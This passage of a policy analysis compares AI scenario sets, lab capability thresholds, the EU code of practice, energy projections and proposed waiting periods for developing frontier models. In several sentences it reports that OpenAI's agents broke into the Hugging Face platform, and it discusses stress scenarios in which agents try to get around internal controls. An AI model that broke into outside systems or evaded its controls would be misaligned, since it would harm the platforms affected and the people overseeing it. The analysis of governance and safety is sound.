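| Horizon | 2030, with notes on 2040 | About 2029 | 2030 |
| Intended users | UK departments | Policymakers, especially in Europe | National security officials |
| Some of the futures left out | Take-off under human control; very capable AI that few people use | Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Lasting human-level AI; uncontrollable AI short of superintelligence |

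The share of scenarios in a set that include an outcome does not show how likely that outcome is. Three of the five Canadian scenarios contain a superintelligence, while one of the five British scenarios has AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. A minister who treated these shares as probabilities would put the chance of such AI at 60% after reading the Canadian report and 20% after reading the British one.

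There is also no single obvious set for everyone to use. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list seven other AI scenario studies, including *AI 2027* and a 2024 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the British government plans with its own set and the Canadian government with another, each may be well prepared, but their plans will be hard to compare.

### How the sets compare with events

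GO-Science's revisions show where its 2023 scenarios had become outdated. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. The successor to "AI Wild West" has a capability score of 1 instead of 3, because the systems it describes would now represent a slowdown. The 2023 scenario about job losses relied on specialised systems, but by 2026 general-purpose agents were taking on long programming tasks.

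Geopolitics also changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less to train than Western competitors, and American policy moved from safety towards growth. Readers of the 2023 set were partly prepared for this, because its "AI Wild West" scenario included capable systems under authoritarian governments.

GO-Science prepared the first set for the November 2023 summit, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025. The replacement did not come until 31 months after the summit. Over roughly the same period, by METR's measure, the length of software task that the best models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every three months.

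The 2026 report also cites an older estimate of one doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 4 minutes would have reached only about 39 minutes by February 2026. Two measurements give only a rough trend, but an official who planned with the slower estimate would have been badly wrong within two years.

By August 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform, while AI was advancing quickly but had not reached superintelligence. All three sets gave little attention to this kind of incident at that stage of progress. In the UK set, AI systems escape control if progress slows (Open Frontier) or takes off, but generally behave as intended in the two scenarios where progress continues. The Canadian organisers made AI controllable in every scenario short of superintelligence, although they mention a risk of accidents. CFG treated misaligned AI as a lesser concern unless AI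 was speeding up AI research.

The UK scenarios describe 2030, so the break-in does not refute them. In Augmented Growth, earlier incidents prompted governments and companies to make AI safer. But a department that wanted to test a plan against disobedient agents under continued progress would have had to write that scenario itself. All three teams probably omitted it because controlling weaker systems seemed easier. They had also used much the same method, and CFG took the publication of the UK set as support for its own approach. As with coal in the climate scenarios, comparing several sets would not have revealed the mistake.

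"Plateau" has been less accurate. In that scenario, progress has flattened and money for large training runs has become scarce by late 2026, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate. The scenario's dates were wrong, but it is still useful as a description of how progress might slow.

### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI with planning for a war over Taiwan. Defence planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected. The review therefore advises governments to include early arrival of AGI among their contingencies. It warns against planning around comfortable futures, because preparations for a hard case often help in an easier one.

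This is not always true. In the earlier example of the testing centre, the plan built for take-off did worst if progress was slow. The review accepts that excessive precaution does harm that is easy to overlook, such as research that nobody starts. It recommends investing first in things that are useful on any timeline, including technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums.

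For everything else, the review recommends triggers, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would force planners to revise assumptions based on long timelines. The evidence should also suit the decision, so security measures should respond to what AI can do, and support for workers should respond to what happens in the labour market.

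The software trigger could come sooner than officials expect. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, nearly seven times the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026. If that length doubles every three months, AI would reach 80 hours around October 2026. If it doubles every seven months, AI would get there around September 2027. METR counts a task length as reached when AI succeeds half the time, so a government would also have to decide what success rate sets off the trigger. A department that checked once a year could notice many months late. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, issued two updates between editions in 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

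The review also gives an argument for sharing one forecast. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the semiconductor industry. Companies kept to it because they expected their competitors to, and suppliers could plan years ahead. But chip companies wanted the target to come true, while a government might want to delay an AI milestone that labs are racing to reach. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and labs share social circles and incentives, so a common forecast may also spread their errors.

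### What 26 rounds of a game found

RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people play through an AI crisis. Each starts with an emergency that could also be a step towards a transformed world. In the first series, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), someone playing the National Security Advisor led the participants as they worked out what the emergency meant. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, writes that the exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

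*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 other games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society, and each game used one of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" or "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing support could cope. The report's main conclusion is that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

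Repeating a few scenarios, rather than giving each group its own, let RAND see which worries kept coming back. However, the games assume that a crisis is happening, so the players' agreement is not evidence that one will come. The exercise itself may also have influenced their warnings, since the transport experts described earlier moved towards whatever scenario they had spent the day on. The list of things that players looked for and did not have is a more reliable result.

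An economic model can then show how large a shock would have to be before the missing tools mattered. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three levels of change by 2030. In the modest case, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, which existing benefits could easily absorb. In the extreme case, the economy grows by 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. A labour ministry could test its benefit system against shocks between these two cases to find where it starts to fail.

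### The problem of picking a favourite

If a set of scenarios doesn't include probabilities, each department can use whichever scenario suits it, much as many climate researchers came to rely on RCP8.5 alone.

Suppose the Treasury plans its budget around Augmented Growth, in which wages rise and unemployment stays stable, while the welfare department plans around Transformation Economy, in which only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. If AI displaced 2 million people, 1 million would stay out of work. At £15,000 each in benefits and lost taxes, they would cost £15 billion a year. The welfare department asks for that money, and the Treasury refuses because unemployment stays stable in its scenario, even though both departments used the government's shared baseline.

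In its guidance, GO-Science asks departments which scenario is best for Britain or for their own objectives, and suggests working backwards from a preferred future to the steps that would bring it about. That is a sensible way to choose a goal, but after a workshop on the future they want, officials may use the same future to test whether their plans are safe.

GO-Science tells departments to test each policy against all five scenarios, and expects the real future to combine elements of several. Giving the scenarios likelihoods would not remove the temptation to plan for only one. If the office gave Augmented Growth a 40% chance and every other scenario 15%, many departments would plan for Augmented Growth alone, even though it would probably not happen. Departments can also have good reasons to concentrate on different futures. The defence ministry, for example, needs to know much more about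 an arms race than the transport ministry does.

This reply is convincing about probabilities but weaker about enforcement. GO-Science offers advice and support, whereas the Federal Reserve can require every bank to use the same scenarios. Departments may follow the instruction to use all five only when it is convenient.

The Treasury could supply some of the missing pressure, because departments need its approval for large spending. It could ask departments to include results for all five scenarios in every major spending request that depends on AI. That might be too much work for a small team, so the Treasury could let a department skip a scenario if the department explained why its plan would still succeed there. Under that rule, the health department could have left out Slow Burn only by showing that its plans would work with much less help from AI.

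## What AI laws, lab policies and standards assume about the future

Few AI rules call for testing a plan against a set of scenarios, as the British government asks its departments to do. Most of the rules that AI labs follow apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whenever that happens, so people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. But they still have to guess how fast AI will improve, mainly to decide how early to prepare.

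### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could cause severe harm unless its developer adds new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such thresholds among the features that twelve developers' safety policies share. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Laws in California, New York and the EU have since built on these policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

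Suppose the lab and the cybersecurity agency in the earlier example agree on a rule. Before the lab sells an agent that can complete month-long projects, it must show that thieves could not easily copy the model. The lab expects the rule to apply in 2027 and the agency expects 2035, but neither has to persuade the other. The security will be in place in 2027 if the lab is right, and nobody will have to pay for it eight years early if the agency is.

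The leading labs' policies work in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- AI that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a chemical or biological weapon
- AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI with enough access and autonomy that sabotage by it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely
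- AI that could automate the work of large research teams, or speed it up dramatically

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

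Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", and the company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

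Each lab therefore has its own thresholds, tests and judges. A model that crosses one lab's threshold might not cross another's, so the labs' results are hard to compare. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. According to coordination theory, compatibility brings the largest gains in test procedures and definitions.

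### Where an assumed trajectory remains

A capability threshold has no date, but safeguards take time to build. If they take L months and the capability doubles every d months, the lab has to start building them when its models are still a factor of 2^(L/d) below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is a month-long project, or about 160 hours of work, and the safeguards take six months, the lab has to start when its models can do projects of 160/2^(6/d) hours.

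| Time for task length to double | Task length at which the lab must start |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 88 hours |
| 3 months | 40 hours |
| 6 weeks | 10 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A lab that expected this to double every seven months could have waited 20 months before starting, and one that expected a doubling every three months could have waited only five. A lab that expected a doubling every six weeks would already have been late. The lab and the agency can therefore agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether work should begin this year.

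Anthropic tried to build such a margin into the first version of its policy, which included a sixfold safety buffer in its testing method. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how models would improve, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The same revision lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

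Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three months, it grows two- to fourfold between reports. To help cover changes between reports, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

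Some of Anthropic's safety goals have target dates. In February 2026 it aimed to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October. Such a date has to allow enough time for the research, but it is useful only if attackers do not become much more capable in the meantime.

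Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends more directly on a trajectory. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubled pace means two years of baseline progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow ninefold, so a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

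To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would improve without much help from AI. It revised the test in July to address cases where AI speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is not met in such cases, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

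In November, Anthropic nevertheless decided that it had met the threshold. According to an amendment to its share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on the models it expects to build and how fast its work is advancing, not on the behaviour of its existing models. In the safety report for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Acting on an expectation gives the company more time to prepare, but outsiders have much less evidence to check it.

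The choice of thresholds also reflects a view of which dangers will matter. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks. None of Anthropic's four thresholds specifically covers them, although Anthropic has other policies on misuse. Such choices can become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed into law.

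### Scenarios about competitors

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other labs did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its commitments now depend on which of three scenarios it believes it is in.

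| Scenario | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

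Anthropic's commitment to pause does not cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is when a lab would feel the most pressure to go ahead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than leaving in place promises that a company would break.

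### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply with parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Developers may show that they comply in other ways. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", currently defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

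This computing threshold also rests on an unstated forecast that dangerous models will keep needing that much computation. If training became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer in 2027 would need only about a ninth of the computation to match a 2025 model trained at the threshold, so the new model would fall below the threshold. AI Frontiers notes that the threshold may change.

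Developers that follow the code have to write "systemic risk scenarios" for each serious risk they identify. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For example, a scenario could describe how criminals use a model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down several hospitals at once. The developer then tests whether its model could help at each step. These stress scenarios do not describe how fast AI will advance. Each developer chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so two developers could test for quite different attacks.

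The code also asks for a forecast. Each developer divides risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its models have not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions. Each developer therefore produces a different trajectory.

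Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission has discussed structured forecasting methods with the code's signatories and is considering combining forecasts from across the industry. A combined forecast would help a regulator decide how many testers to hire, but an average could mislead it. Suppose three labs each have a 30% chance of reaching a dangerous cyber tier in 2027. The average is 30%, but the chance that at least one lab gets there is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if their chances are independent, and closer to 30% if their progress rises and falls together. The Commission would therefore need the individual forecasts, collected before any lab has seen the others', and some idea of how closely the labs' progress is linked.

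### European standards for high-risk AI

In May 2023 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, until the end of April 2025 to write standards supporting the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI missed that date. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that depend on these standards. For most uses, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026.

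The standards apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing credit applications. Because the law defines these uses by the purpose the supplier gives the system, the standards don't depend on a forecast of AI capability. But the law also requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and stop it. This requirement is reasonable for a program that scores job applications, but it would be much harder to meet for an agent that works alone for a month and does a year's worth of human work.

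Three and a half years passed between the request and the end of 2026. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI can complete would have grown 64-fold in that time. A record-keeping standard could still work almost unchanged, but one that assumes a person can follow what the system is doing might not. The committee could identify the requirements that depend on a person keeping up and name an event that would reopen them, much as RAND advises governments to use triggers.

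### Energy planning with one central case

Electricity companies cannot wait for a threshold to be crossed before they build. A data centre can be running in two to three years, but the wider energy system needs longer, according to *Energy demand from AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency. The report uses one central projection, the Base Case, and three sensitivity cases that change some of its assumptions. The table shows its projections of data centre electricity consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024.

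| Case | What differs from the Base Case | Consumption in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI and fewer bottlenecks | More than 1,700 TWh |
| Base Case | | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Better hardware and software | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake and more bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

The 2026 edition hardly changed the central case for 2030, which rose from 945 to 950 TWh according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the first report. The only significant revision lowered the Lift-Off case in the near term, because companies cannot build data centres fast enough. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows the bottlenecks, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips, on a timeline of up to about six years. The agency sees a possible upside after 2030, as investment relieves these shortages.

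IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand rose by 17% that year, to roughly 485 TWh. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 1,060 TWh in 2030, whereas the Base Case projects growth of about 14% a year. This projection therefore depends on the bottlenecks slowing growth a little.

One central case suits this kind of planning because power companies, grid operators and governments can all use the same figure, and a power line that opens two years early will probably still have customers. The sensitivity cases show how far off the figure could be, but the agency does not assign them probabilities.

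The cases vary efficiency, uptake and bottlenecks, but not what AI can do. The 2030 figure changed by about half a percent in a year, while many forecasts of AI capability shifted by a year or more. The two can move separately because better software can make AI far more capable on chips companies already have. Grid planners can therefore largely ignore the dispute about take-off until 2030, but a labour ministry should not take the stable energy figure as evidence that AI is advancing steadily.

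### Minimum controls under the White House accord

Two pending American decisions need different scenarios. One comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The accord does not assume superintelligence, because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

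These standards need one shared reference scenario for the next year or so, in which agents keep improving at the current pace and do a growing share of the companies' own research. It has to be shared because the auditors must judge six companies by the same definitions, which have to be written in less than two months. The standards also need a stress scenario in which agents try to get around the controls, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Scenarios for the 2030s can wait if the standards include a trigger for their own revision. The trigger could be a company reporting that AI has doubled its pace of progress, which Anthropic has in effect already done.

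### The proposed waiting period

The other decision is whether Congress should make labs wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Amodei's thinking about the future changed during 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had mostly asked for policies that kept options open, such as transparency laws, partly because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower progress based on a specific trajectory, in which AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

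*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law with a "speed limit". As Lifland quotes the proposal, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could also grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

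A fixed wait before a lab's researchers can use a new model has more effect as progress speeds up. If the lab produces a new model every six months, a 60-day wait keeps them on the older model for a third of the time. If it produces one every 60 days, they are always one model behind, and at one every 30 days, always two behind. Legislators can adopt such a rule without agreeing on a date for take-off.

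But they need a take-off scenario to choose the length of the wait. Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by just 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. In the Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore too short to delay superintelligence by a year or more.

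Legislators also need a scenario in which a foreign rival keeps developing AI even if their own country pauses. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. They disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe as well as how fast it will advance, so a scenario must include safety work to test either position.

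In a slow-progress scenario, the wait would do little good, but it would also do little harm if AI contributed little to research. It would do more harm in a middle case, where AI is useful to researchers but no take-off follows, because labs would repeatedly put off using their best tool.

### When progress is too fast to measure

A threshold is useful only if somebody notices in time that a model has reached it. Critics doubt that this will be possible during a take-off, and events in 2026 give them some support. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after tests over the previous few days. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so a lab that had not already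 prepared them would have been too late.

The institutions that would do the measuring are also incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the rules OpenAI proposed to American policymakers set out how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure capabilities, define thresholds or appoint assessors.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that uncertainty need not count in the lab's favour. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Under such a rule, slow measurement delays the model rather than the safeguards. The current policy drops this rule and commits the company only to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Such a rule could work reasonably well for public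 releases, which outsiders can see. It would be weaker for models used internally, because the lab loses research time by waiting and usually decides for itself whether its case is good enough.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project therefore prefer to limit the computing power that labs may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips and hours without knowing what a model can do. But somebody has to choose the limit, and it slows research in every scenario, including one in which progress is slow and the danger is years away. A lab that expects take-off might accept slower research now, but an agency that expects nothing similar before 2035 has little reason to. This makes a computing limit harder to agree on than a threshold.
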